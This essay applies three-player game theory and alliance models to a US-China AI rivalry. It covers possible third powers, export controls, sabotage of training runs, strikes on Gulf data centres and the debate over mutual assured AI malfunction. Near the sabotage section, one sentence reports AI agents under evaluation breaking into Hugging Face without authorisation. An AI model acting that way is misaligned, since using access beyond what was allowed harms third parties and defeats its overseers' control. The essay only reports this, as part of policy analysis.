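# Three-player duels and strategic triangles as models of a three-way AI rivalry

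## Why three players behave differently from two

Game theorists, sociologists and political scientists have all modeled rivalry among three parties, and they hold that it works differently from rivalry between two. Game theorists study a three-person duel in which, under some rules, the worst shot is the most likely to survive. Sociologists study which two of three people will form an alliance, and what a bystander gains when others quarrel. Political scientists have applied the same questions to great powers, most famously the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War.

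The United States and China lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time) and in compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), but a third power might come to matter by catching up or by choosing a side. Each leader would then have to decide whether to court that power, ignore it or hold it back, a decision that a two-player model cannot represent.

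### What the third player adds

A coalition, a bystander and a choice of target all require at least three people. Two flatmates who disagree about the heating can argue, compromise or leave the matter unresolved. If a third person moves in, two of the three can outvote the other. If the newcomer doesn't care about the heating, both of the others have a reason to be nice to her, and she may be let off some chores as a result. Anyone with a grievance also has to decide whom to confront first, because a dispute with one flatmate may change how the other votes.

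Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, point out that a duellist has only one sensible strategy, which is to fire at the opponent and never waste a shot. A player's accuracy is the probability that a shot removes its target. If chance decides who fires next, a player with accuracy *a* beats a player with accuracy *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player who always hits therefore wins two out of three duels against one who hits half the time. Letting the weaker player fire first can make that player the favourite, but otherwise the better shot is favoured.

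Adding a third player changes the players' interests as well as their options. In *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, Frank Zagare and Branislav Slantchev call a game zero-sum when the players' interests are diametrically opposed. A two-player duel is zero-sum because whatever improves one player's chances worsens the other's. In a three-player duel, two players who each want to be the only survivor remain enemies, but they can both gain from the removal of the third.

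One argument in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) is that three great powers have three bilateral relations where two have one, so a war can start in three places. This is correct, but it would be equally true of three separate duels. An analysis published by NSI, an American defence-research firm, considers a defender of the existing order who faces two dissatisfied nuclear powers at once. Deterrence theory, which was developed around pairs of states, is still adequate if the two challengers act independently, in separate disputes. A new theory is needed only when what happens in one dispute alters the other.

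### Five families of model

The truel adds a third gunman to the duel, and each player tries to be the last one standing. The problem began as a published puzzle in the 1940s, and the economist Martin Shubik named it in the 1960s. Since the two better shots often have most to fear from each other, the worst shot can end up with the best chance of surviving, and under some rules does better still by firing at nobody. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, list applications to competing firms, political conflict, voting and lobbying. The survival of the weakest is not a general law because, as they warn, the outcome depends strictly on the rules, such as who fires first and whether the players fire in turn or all at once.

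Coalition theory studies who sides with whom. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates in mathematical form two classical theories from sociology, by Theodore Caplow and William Gamson. Caplow began with triads, including the family of two parents and a child, and argued that who joins whom depends mainly on how strong each member is compared with the other two. Gamson's 1961 theory covers groups of various sizes and agrees with Caplow's for groups of three. Gamson also concluded that the game theory of his day gave no basis for describing the coalitions people actually form. His conclusion matters here because it is easy to confuse what three rational players should do with what three real players will do.

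In 1908, the German sociologist Georg Simmel asked who profits when two parties quarrel. Nicholas Spykman's summary in *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* gives the third party three possible roles. It can be a neutral mediator or arbitrator who serves the whole group. It can be the *tertius gaudens* ("the third who rejoices"), who benefits from a quarrel between the others. Or it can divide and rule (*divide et impera*), setting the others against each other for its own ends. None of these roles can exist between only two parties. Spykman's summary also rules them out for groups larger than three, which seems doubtful, since a committee of five can have a mediator. Nooteboom (2006), in *Simmel's Treatise on the Triad (1908)*, found that most research on alliances between firms was still about pairs, and that even studies of networks mostly treated a network as a collection of pairs.

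In a strategic triangle, three states each recognise that all three matter, and the relation between any two depends on each one's relation with the third. *The Strategic Triangle* (Dittmer, 1981) sets out these two conditions and applies the model to Washington, Moscow and Beijing. It describes three patterns: in the *ménage à trois*, all three are on good terms; in the stable marriage, two are on good terms and shut out the third; in the romantic triangle, one player, the pivot, plays two suitors off against each other. Players try to preserve a pattern they like through a treaty or a shared ideology, and periodic crises test whether the commitment holds. Dittmer treats each state as a single rational actor and leaves out domestic politics, so the model doesn't explain a change of government that upsets an alliance.

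Theories of tripolar systems are about war. A pole is a state strong enough that even the strongest state must treat it as a rival, and a tripolar system is an international system with exactly three poles. Motin rightly distinguishes this from a strategic triangle, which any three states can form, however unequal they are. Tripolarity describes how power is spread across the whole system. The political scientist Randall Schweller holds that tripolar systems are especially unstable, whereas Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, finds a well-defined sense in which three is the most stable number. They may disagree partly because they use words differently. Motin separates peace, the absence of war, from stability, the survival of the structure, so a stable system could still have bloody wars. The evidence is also thin. Motin finds no tripolar system in the modern era and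 takes cases from the ancient Mediterranean and early imperial China instead.

### The four inputs

To apply any of these models, an analyst first has to decide who the players are, how strong each one is, what each can do to the others, and whether agreements are binding. The models are rarely useful for making these choices, which account for much of the disagreement about any real triangle.

Motin counts the United States, China and Russia as today's three great powers. He excludes Germany and Japan because they lack large militaries and nuclear weapons, and the European Union because it is an organisation of independent states with no unity of command. Other scholars count only one or two great powers. Motin's criteria suit his subject, large wars, but there is no reason to expect the resulting list to apply to AI. Unity of command still matters for AI, because a model that treats a loose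 group of countries as one player will predict moves that nobody in the group has the authority to make.

Strength is hard to compare across the models because they measure it in different units. In the truel it is a player's probability of hitting the target. In coalition theory and in most work on tripolar systems it is an amount, so two weak players can add their shares and compare the sum with the strongest player's share. An amount does not convert into a probability. A country with half as much compute as its rival might be nearly as likely as the rival to succeed in crippling the other's AI programme, or it might have no chance at all. Existing strength also differs from potential strength. Motin treats population and wealth as latent power, which states need in order to build armed forces but which he does not count as power itself. The same distinction applies to an AI power with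 plenty of money but few chips.

The input that people most often leave unstated is what one player can do to another. In a truel, a shot removes its target, and the shooter gains nothing else. In wars between great powers, the winners usually take what the loser had. Motin gives an example with three powers that hold nine, six and three points of strength. If the two stronger powers defeat the weakest and share its points, the strongest ends with eleven and its ally with seven. The gap between them grows from three points to four, whereas it would have stayed at three if the weakest power's resources had simply vanished. For AI, the equivalent is a disabling shot, an act by which one power removes another from the contest or sets it back so far that it no longer counts. Whether such an act destroys the target's capability or transfers it will matter a great deal.

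Finally, truel models differ in whether players can make binding agreements, which the parties will keep even when doing so no longer suits them. Players in the standard truel cannot make pacts, although there is a separate literature on cooperative truels in which they can. States fall in between, because they often sign treaties but no higher authority enforces them. The expected length of the contest may partly substitute for enforcement. Dorraki and colleagues report an argument from earlier research on truels that players who see a definite end to the game behave less responsibly than players who expect it to continue indefinitely, since the second group may later face consequences for what they do now. By this argument, participants who believe a race has a finish line would be less likely to keep their agreements.

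### One contest with a single input changed

Amengual and Toral analyze a truel among three players, A, B and C. A hits every time, B hits 80% of the time and C hits half the time. At each step, a randomly chosen survivor fires at an opponent of their choice. The truel ends when one player is left.

When each player chooses its own target, A aims at B, while B and C both aim at A. This is the only equilibrium in this truel, meaning the only set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. C, the worst shot, survives most often, and A, the best shot, survives least often.

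Suppose A and B can make a binding pact to eliminate C first. Amengual and Toral don't analyze pacts, but they give the survival chances when A and B both aim at C, as they would under such a pact. C's best reply is to aim at A, but this helps C very little.

| Rules | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| Binding pact of A and B against C | 43.4% | 48.1% | 8.5% |

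The players, their accuracies and the effect of a shot are the same in both rows. C goes from favourite to near-certain loser because the other two players can keep a promise, which also makes both of them better off.

A and B will both break the promise unless it is binding. Suppose B pretends to keep it but shoots at A while A is still aiming at C. B's chance rises from 48.1% to 54.1%, and A's drops to 24.2%. A could likewise raise its own chance from 43.4% to 48.3% by turning on B first. Each does better by cheating whether or not the other cheats, so both cheat. That returns them to the first row of the table, where each is worse off than under the pact. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and C does as well as it does in the original game only because of it. So the claim that the weakest of three AI powers is safe because the other two are busy with each other depends partly on those two being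 unable to verify and enforce a deal.

Changing what a hit does can affect the outcome as much as allowing agreements. Amengual and Toral also consider a version in which a hit converts the target instead of killing it, as when three people argue until they all hold one opinion. Pacts are again not allowed, and the accuracies are still 100%, 80% and 50%. A's first success now gives its opinion a second advocate who is as persuasive as A, and the chances of prevailing become 38.6% for A's opinion, 37.8% for B's and 23.4% for C's. C drops from first to last, although in equilibrium all three players aim where they did before.

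## Choosing the third player: candidates for a third AI power

The United States and China fill two of the places in any model of a three-way AI rivalry. It is much less clear who, if anyone, should fill the third. Even outside AI, Motin's count of three great powers is disputed. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* counts one, arguing that only the United States can project military force across the globe. Lind (2024) counts two, leaving out Russia. All three articles describe much the same armies and economies but differ over what to measure and how much of it a state needs to count as a great power.

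Anyone choosing a third AI power has to make both of those decisions without a standard measure of AI strength. If the chosen player is too weak to affect the other two, a three-player model will predict manoeuvres that never happen, and a two-player model would have done better. If a player that matters is left out, some moves by Washington or Beijing will make no sense in a two-way contest.

### The tests a candidate must pass

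In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), Schweller requires a pole to have at least half the capability of the strongest state. The threshold has some logic, since two powers that each have half the leader's strength can just match it by joining forces. But it is a strict test. Lind took a broadly accepted list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 and compared each one's GDP with that of the leading state, decade by decade. The middle half of the 76 comparisons fell between 17% and 45% of the leader's GDP, with a median of 27%. At least three-quarters of them would therefore have failed a half-strength test based on GDP. So would the Soviet Union, which at its peak had about 44% of American GDP, yet it preoccupied the United States for decades.

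This doesn't refute Schweller, because his rule is about capability, and GDP is only one possible proxy for it. Lind's range is also limited, because it describes states that scholars already called great powers. Some of them, such as Austria and Italy, may have owed their place partly to reputation. A quarter of the comparisons fell below 17%, so that figure is a guide to what has been typical, not a minimum.

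Size matters less for a strategic triangle. A country with few chips could meet Dittmer's two conditions, mutual recognition and linked relationships, if it controlled something that both leaders needed. In practice, a candidate would qualify if its actions changed how Washington dealt with Beijing. Both governments are recruiting members for their own AI groupings (Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation), so they evidently care which way other countries lean, but that doesn't mean they treat those countries as equal parties to the contest.

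The candidate must also be able to decide as one actor. Motin leaves out the European Union because it lacks unity of command. He adds that its members still compete with each other for advantage, and that without American protection it would probably lose what cohesion it has.

One reply is that unity of command matters for fighting a war, but Europe can act together in areas that matter more for AI. The EU writes the rules for one of the world's largest markets, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that access to this market has changed how large American technology companies behave. This seems right, but it covers only the powers that member states have handed over. The EU's long-term budget needs unanimous agreement, and every member must also ratify changes to the EU's own sources of revenue. The Dutch government, not the EU, licenses exports by ASML, the Dutch company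 that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. Whether the EU passes the test therefore depends on which moves the model includes, since it acts as one player on a regulation but closer to twenty-seven on a very large loan.

### How the count changes with the measure

China is a good trial case for the half-strength test because almost everyone already treats it as the second AI power. If China fails the test on some measure, the measure is poor, the threshold is too high, or the race has only one leading power.

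The private investment figures are from the 2026 edition of the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, as quoted by Brookings, which warns that the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money that the state directs. The figures for spending that companies had announced for 2025 are from *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The compute shares are from the longer proposal that the post summarises, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The model counts are by South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, and use a list of notable models kept by the research institute Epoch AI. The last two columns give the number of poles if the cut-off is Schweller's half, or 17%, the bottom of Lind's range.

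| Measure | United States | China | China relative to US | Poles at 50% | Poles at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12.4 billion | 4% | 1 | 1 |
| AI spending announced by companies, 2025 | over $300 billion | nearly $100 billion | about 33% | 1 | 2 |
| Share of world AI compute, late 2025 | 75% | 15% | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 59% | 2 | 2 |

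By Schweller's threshold, China is a pole only if power is measured by the number of AI models. Two figures that could both be called "AI investment in 2025" put China at 4% and 33% of the American level. Lind derived the 17% threshold from GDP, and there is no reason why it should apply to chips, but the last column shows how much the result depends on the cut-off.

No candidate qualifies as a third pole under either cut-off. The EU's 5% of world compute is 7% of the American share, and South Korea's eight notable models are 14% of the American total. China and the rest of the world together hold about 25% of world compute, a third of what the United States holds. On these shares, in a model that adds up the strength of allies, no coalition of the others could match the United States, and it would hardly matter whom the third party joined.

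The count of notable models is more generous, perhaps too generous, because it gives a minor release the same weight as the best system in the world. Lind describes a similar fault in a widely used index of national power, which measures population, output and armed forces but takes little account of how advanced a country is. That index shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as Soviet technology was falling behind.

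Test scores are a poor way to judge whether a third power has half the leader's capability, because half of a test score has no fixed meaning. Suppose the best American model answers 90% of the questions on some test and a third power's best model answers 60%. The third power has two-thirds of the leader's score, comfortably more than half, but its model makes four times as many mistakes. If the easy questions are replaced with hard ones, its score may fall to almost nothing while the leader's barely changes, although both models are the same as before. It is probably more informative to ask how many months ago the leader had a model as good as the third power's best one today.

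Another difficulty is combining the measures. According to *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, scholars who define a pole by several kinds of strength at once have never specified how to merge them into one score. The article instead ranks states by military power and treats wealth as a source of that power. It points out that in 1937 the United States had 35% of world manufacturing, the Soviet Union 14% and Germany 11%, yet scholars regard the period as having had several great powers. The United States had not yet turned its wealth into military power.

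AI has a comparable sequence. Money buys chips, developers use the chips to train models, and the models do the work. A count or comparison of models is therefore the best guide to current strength, while investment is a better guide to strength in a few years. An analyst modelling a crisis this winter should look mainly at models and the compute available to run them. For a contest expected around 2030, the analyst should give more weight to investment and planned data centres. China's estimated position then depends heavily on how much state money the analyst believes the published figures omit.

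### Europe, Japan and South Korea

If the United States had 75% of AI compute in late 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%, about 5% was left for everyone else, including Japan, South Korea, India, Russia, the Gulf states, Britain and Canada. None of them could have had more than about a fifteenth of the American amount, and most must have had far less. These figures are rounded and about a year old, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the ranking.

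The EU's main assets are money and customers. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. It offered up to €10 billion of public money and hopes private investors will add €20 billion or more. Five American companies expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, roughly twenty times the combined European sum. Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known model developer, increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers. But European public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Brookings argues that promising part of this spending to suppliers in advance would do more than subsidies, because a company can borrow against a firm order.

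Japan has robots, precision engineering and decades of factory data. Its main national project, Noetra, is building models for robotics and industry with investment from 44 companies and organisations. It plans to train them on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, which leaves it exposed to American export rules. Even in robotics, Japan would fail the half-strength test, measured here against China, which had roughly two million industrial robots at work in 2024, about 4.5 times Japan's number.

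South Korea has a better record in building models. Epoch AI added four more Korean models to its list in the first half of 2026, although Brookings judges that they do not yet match the best American and Chinese systems. South Korea also leads in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need. Treating Japan and South Korea as one player would be a mistake without further evidence, because they still distrust each other over technology transfer.

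All three matter more as suppliers than as competitors. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, argues that analysts should judge influence by who controls which part of the supply chain instead of by economic scale or military spending. ASML is the standard example, because its machines are essential for making advanced chips. Silicon is a less familiar example. Germany and South Korea purify about 69% of the silicon China uses, even though China is the largest producer of the raw material. A country in such a position could hurt a rival many times its size. In truel terms, it would have high accuracy but little strength, a combination the half-strength test misses.

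This is a serious objection to choosing players by size, but bottlenecks are a less dependable source of leverage than they seem. When Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers so that the same leverage wouldn't work again. The country that hosts a bottleneck may also lack full control over it. American export rules, for example, apply to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. A bottleneck probably qualifies a country for a strategic triangle, which only requires that both leaders have to take the country into account, but it doesn't make the country a pole.

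### The Gulf states, India and Russia

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in almost the opposite position to Europe. They have capital and energy, and a few people in each country can commit both quickly. They have far fewer researchers of their own, and although the Emirates have trained the Falcon models, neither country is a leading developer. They also depend on American processors and need the US government's permission to buy them in large numbers.

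Assigning compute by location will overrate the Gulf. If an American company owns the chips in an Abu Dhabi data centre, the Emirates have the building and some bargaining power, but Washington may have more say over what runs there. Liu makes a similar point about data, which American law can reach on American-owned servers abroad. The OECD post describes the American share of compute as what American firms control rather than what is located in the United States.

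Motin considers India the country closest to joining the great powers, but he thinks its dependence on foreign weapons, technology and natural resources still holds it back. In AI, it also depends on imported processors. India has many engineers, a huge domestic market and a single national government, but these assets are easy to overrate. The index of national power that overrated the Soviet Union also ranked India third in 2007, far ahead of Germany and Britain, and Lind doubts that many experts would agree. Counting AI users or engineering graduates could overstate India's strength in the same way.

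Russia has the largest gap between its general ranking as a great power and its ranking as an AI power. Motin includes it because of its large military, self-sufficient arms industry and nuclear arsenal. Lind excludes it because it is close to her economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending. Neither argument has much to do with AI. Russia has a small part of the remaining 5% of compute, and sanctions limit its access to better chips. The political scientist David Baldwin has long objected that power of one kind often doesn't work in another field, and Russia's missiles, for example, don't help it train AI models.

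Russia could, however, destroy data centres. That could make it a formidable third player in a model where players can remove rivals by sabotage or bombardment, even if it is not a contender in the race to build AI. It barely counts in a model where the only way to win is to build better systems first. An analyst who copies a list of great powers into an AI model without deciding between these assumptions has included Russia without a reason.

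### A company as the third player

A frontier AI company acting apart from its government has most of what the other candidates lack. American companies control nearly all of the compute in the American total and train the best American models. A chief executive and a board can also commit resources faster than a group of governments. The five companies behind the $700 billion are spending an average of about $140 billion each this year, four times the total planned cost of the European gigafactories.

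The company lacks legal independence. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. It is hard to model a player as an independent power if its government can shut down its main product overnight.

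Making one of these companies the third player also risks double counting, because the American figures in the table consist largely of what the companies own and spend. Unless the model subtracts the chosen company's compute and investment from the American total, it counts them twice and shows three strong players where there are two. The subtraction could make Washington look surprisingly weak, because once every large company is a separate player, the United States government has legal authority and an army but rather little compute.

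For most purposes it seems better to treat the companies as part of the United States, and as a reason to doubt that the United States always acts as a single player. Motin's objection to the EU applies here in a milder form. Treating a company as a separate player makes sense in a scenario where it could defy a government order or move its operations abroad, but the analyst should then explain how it could do so without the government stopping it.

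### Whether pooling would be enough

The most ambitious proposal is for the middle powers to build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues argue that Europe and its partners, which they call bridge powers, could probably assemble enough computing capacity to do so within a few years. The partners could share the cost of training, which is a large one-time expense no matter how many people later use the model. Running the model costs more as use grows, but each country could pay for its own use. Each could also take a copy of the model and keep control of how it used it.

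On this view, a coalition needs only enough compute for training, so shares of the world total are the wrong measure. Much of the American total serves paying customers. The OECD post puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, rising to several billion within a few years, which Europe could afford. It also cites Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as companies that came close to the leading models while spending less. Governments unwilling to send sensitive data abroad could use federated learning, which trains a shared model while each member's data stays at home.

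Abecassis and colleagues add that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. Because origin alone is enough to qualify, a researcher who grew up in France and has spent fifteen years at a Californian company would count among the 87. The figure shows that many leading researchers have a tie to some other country, but we can infer little from it about how many would move back, or whether those who did would agree on which country to move to.

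The main argument against the proposal is that frontier AI will keep advancing while the coalition negotiates. Abecassis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The record since they wrote is not encouraging. The OECD post expected five European gigafactories, each with over 100,000 AI chips, by 2027, but Brookings now expects the first to open around the middle of 2028. The EU set a €20 billion goal for gigafactories in February 2025, and the July 2026 tender offers at most half that in public money. Over roughly the same period, the largest American companies raised their planned annual spending from more than $300 billion to more than $700 billion. The two totals don't cover exactly the same companies or kinds of spending, but the increase is clear.

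The two sides are also estimating different costs. One training run costs several billion dollars, but that is a poor guide to the cost of staying in the race, because a frontier developer must also pay for experiments and failed attempts, then do it all again for the next model. Brookings estimates that a credible programme in industrial AI, including energy, chips and deployment, would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that the most likely European and national sources could supply tens of billions.

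Chinese developers release cheap, open-weight models close to the frontier, which anyone can download and run. A coalition could adapt one of these and save most of the cost of training. It would also have some protection against being cut off, because nobody can take back a copy that is already on a European server. But these models also make it harder to persuade taxpayers to fund a rival, and a coalition that depends on the next Chinese release would have little independence as a third power.

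Pooling would probably be enough to produce one good model, and that might be all the members want. Brookings recommends aiming for enough capacity and choice to avoid subordination, and Liu prefers small coalitions built around particular products to attempting self-sufficiency. Pooling looks much less promising as a way to become a pole. All the compute outside the United States and China is about 10% of the world total, or 13% of the American amount. If every one of those countries joined and the United States built nothing in the meantime, the coalition would still need nearly four times as much compute to reach half the American amount, which is Schweller's threshold for a pole.

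Motin's objection applies more strongly to a coalition than to the EU, because a coalition would begin without common institutions. Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus had a company with its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and binding orders from airlines. Gaia-X, a project for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American providers. Brookings therefore proposes that members get access in proportion to their contributions and that a supermajority approves major decisions, so that no single country can block them. With rules like these, the coalition might be able to act as one player some years before it had enough compute to count as a pole.

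## Defining the shot: how one AI power could disable another

With the players chosen, an analyst has to decide what they can do to one another. In a truel, a player fires and the target either drops out or carries on unharmed. Governments have no such weapon against a rival's AI industry. They can refuse to sell it chips, withhold minerals, corrupt its training runs or bomb its data centres, and each of these acts resembles a gunshot in some respects only. The standard truel makes five assumptions about a shot:

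- A hit removes one chosen target and harms nobody else.
- Every player knows the shooter's accuracy.
- Everyone sees who fired, at whom, and with what result.
- Firing costs the shooter a turn and nothing more.
- A player cannot hit back after being hit.

Removal is the hardest of these to judge, because AI programmes rarely stop but can fall behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. On that estimate, a six-month setback to the United States would have left the two level, and the same setback to China would have left it a year behind, but neither country would have been out of the contest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, however, expect that a country able to automate AI research completely could turn a short lead into an unbeatable one. If they are right,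 a year's delay just before full automation might eliminate a competitor that could have recovered from the same delay earlier. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how long the contest will last before deciding which acts count as disabling shots.

### Export controls and other supply cut-offs

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so chip controls have a longer record than the other acts. Their strictness has varied. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, then let them resume that summer. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case.

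China has kept developing AI models despite the controls. In late 2025 it had about a fifth as much compute as the United States, but it produced more than half as many notable models that year. The controls presumably explain some of the shortage of compute, but American companies also spend much more, and the figures don't separate the two causes. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, and attributed part of the saving to better algorithms.

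A chip embargo slows the growth of a rival's compute but leaves its installed chips running. Suppose the leader's compute doubles every year and a rival starts with a fifth as much. If the rival could neither buy nor make another chip, it would have a tenth of the leader's compute after one year and a fortieth after three. By then it might well no longer be a contender. But China makes its own chips, and the US government has repeatedly changed which foreign chips China may buy. The actual controls have weakened China, but only a much tighter and longer embargo could disable it.

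Export controls pass the visibility test because governments publish them, but they fail the cost test because the shooter's own companies lose sales. The controls also burden bystanders such as Japan and the Gulf states, which rely on American chips.

China can retaliate by restricting mineral exports. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export several rare-earth metals and magnets. Within weeks, some carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to halt production lines. China announced wider controls in October 2025 and suspended them for a year in November, after a deal with the United States. The quick reversal suggests that cutting off minerals is more useful as a bargaining threat than as a way to remove a rival. Targeted countries also adapt, as South Korea did when Japan restricted its supply of chipmaking chemicals in 2019.

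Losing access to equipment may be more serious. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. A few months would inconvenience a country that already had plenty of chips, but several years could be disabling. The method would also affect who got hurt. A government can single out one buyer by refusing an export licence, but if production stopped at a factory that supplies everyone, the shooter would run short too.

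A supplier can also withhold finished models, although Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 affected American users as well as foreign ones. China would lose little from such a cut-off because it has its own models. A third power that only rented access to American models could lose frontier AI overnight, which might disable it.

### Cyber sabotage of training

The published debate about sabotage cites no confirmed case of a government wrecking a rival's training run. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no sabotage has happened, because training runs also fail for innocent reasons and a victim might never learn the cause.

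The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. According to the essay, an attack on AI hardware would probably fall short similarly, because the equipment differs from site to site and operators can switch it off once they notice the attack. Developers also monitor a model closely while training it, and can return to an earlier saved version. In the war games that the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. This is a small sample, as the essay notes, and war games partly reflect what their designers believe.

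Sabotage could do more lasting damage by making the victim distrust its own systems. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might insert hidden code into an American model, or claim to have done so, and that the United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. A false claim would take almost no effort, but nobody would believe a government for long if it made several.

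A "shot" may occur without any government deciding to take it. OpenAI and the testing organisation METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents under evaluation had broken into the company Hugging Face without authorisation.

### The Gulf data centres

Military forces have now hit large commercial data centres in a war. Early on 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones damaged three Amazon sites in the Gulf. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes Amazon as saying that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged one in Bahrain by exploding nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Iran had deliberately aimed at the data centres.

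Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that Amazon's data centres in the two countries were still offline, more than six months after the first strikes. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that some of the data losses would be permanent. The war was still going on, so the difficulty of making repairs in a war zone may have prolonged the outage as much as the original damage did.

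Even so, the strikes did little to weaken the United States as an AI power. The sites ran cloud services for businesses across the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to its data centres elsewhere. Amazon has sites on several continents and can keep operating without these three. If the drones were meant for the United States, much of the damage fell on third parties. Amazon's customers in Dubai have fewer alternatives than the company does, and the Emirates and Bahrain had been relying on data centres for part of their economic future.

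The episode is also a limited precedent for the US–China rivalry, because Iran was already at war and had no nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. The Gulf strikes fit this view, since the fighting had started for other reasons. But Delaney points out that attacks on AI sites would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

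### The case for sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks could restrain a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Rivals would have reason to sabotage a state's project because the state might use sole control of superintelligence to acquire weapons they could not resist, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to race. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking each other because each could retaliate.

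Under MAIM, rivals would act in advance, starting with covert sabotage and moving up an "escalation ladder" to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes, with a chance for the target to stop at each stage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because security at most AI companies is lax. They see the arrangement as temporary, needing to hold only for some years until governments could verify a more stable one.

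Delaney breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives each a rough probability. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. If it does, there is a 60% chance that China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The product is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the whole process delays AI by six months or more.

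The 25% figure seems to be mislabelled. It is the chance that the United States suffers the six-month delay and then also gives up the race. The delay is already part of the step in which China attacks, so the chance of the delay is 70% of 60%, or 42%. On these estimates, a serious wound is considerably more likely than anything close to removal. Accuracy would be the chance that an attack succeeds once launched, so neither number measures it, because both allow for the possibility that China never attacks.

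### Objections and replies

A saboteur has to know when to act, and AI Frontiers describes two ways to misjudge this. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, or it might miss a new algorithm that matters more than any number of chips. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what researchers have discovered inside it.

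Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race itself and say it would happen even without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because misjudgement is more likely to start a war when both governments have prepared attacks and announced that they might use them. Without those preparations, governments that misjudge each other may simply spend too much on AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", repeating a phrase from an earlier critique he wrote with two colleagues at the research organisation RAND.

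Governments would also have to decide where to draw the line for an attack. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as an example. MIRI replies that this would leave almost no time to respond, and that AI will probably take over research gradually, so there would be no day on which a rival could say that the line had been crossed. Under MAIM, governments are supposed to use the threat of attack to win inspections, but they would first need something like inspections to know when the threat should apply. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute, which are easier to monitor. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

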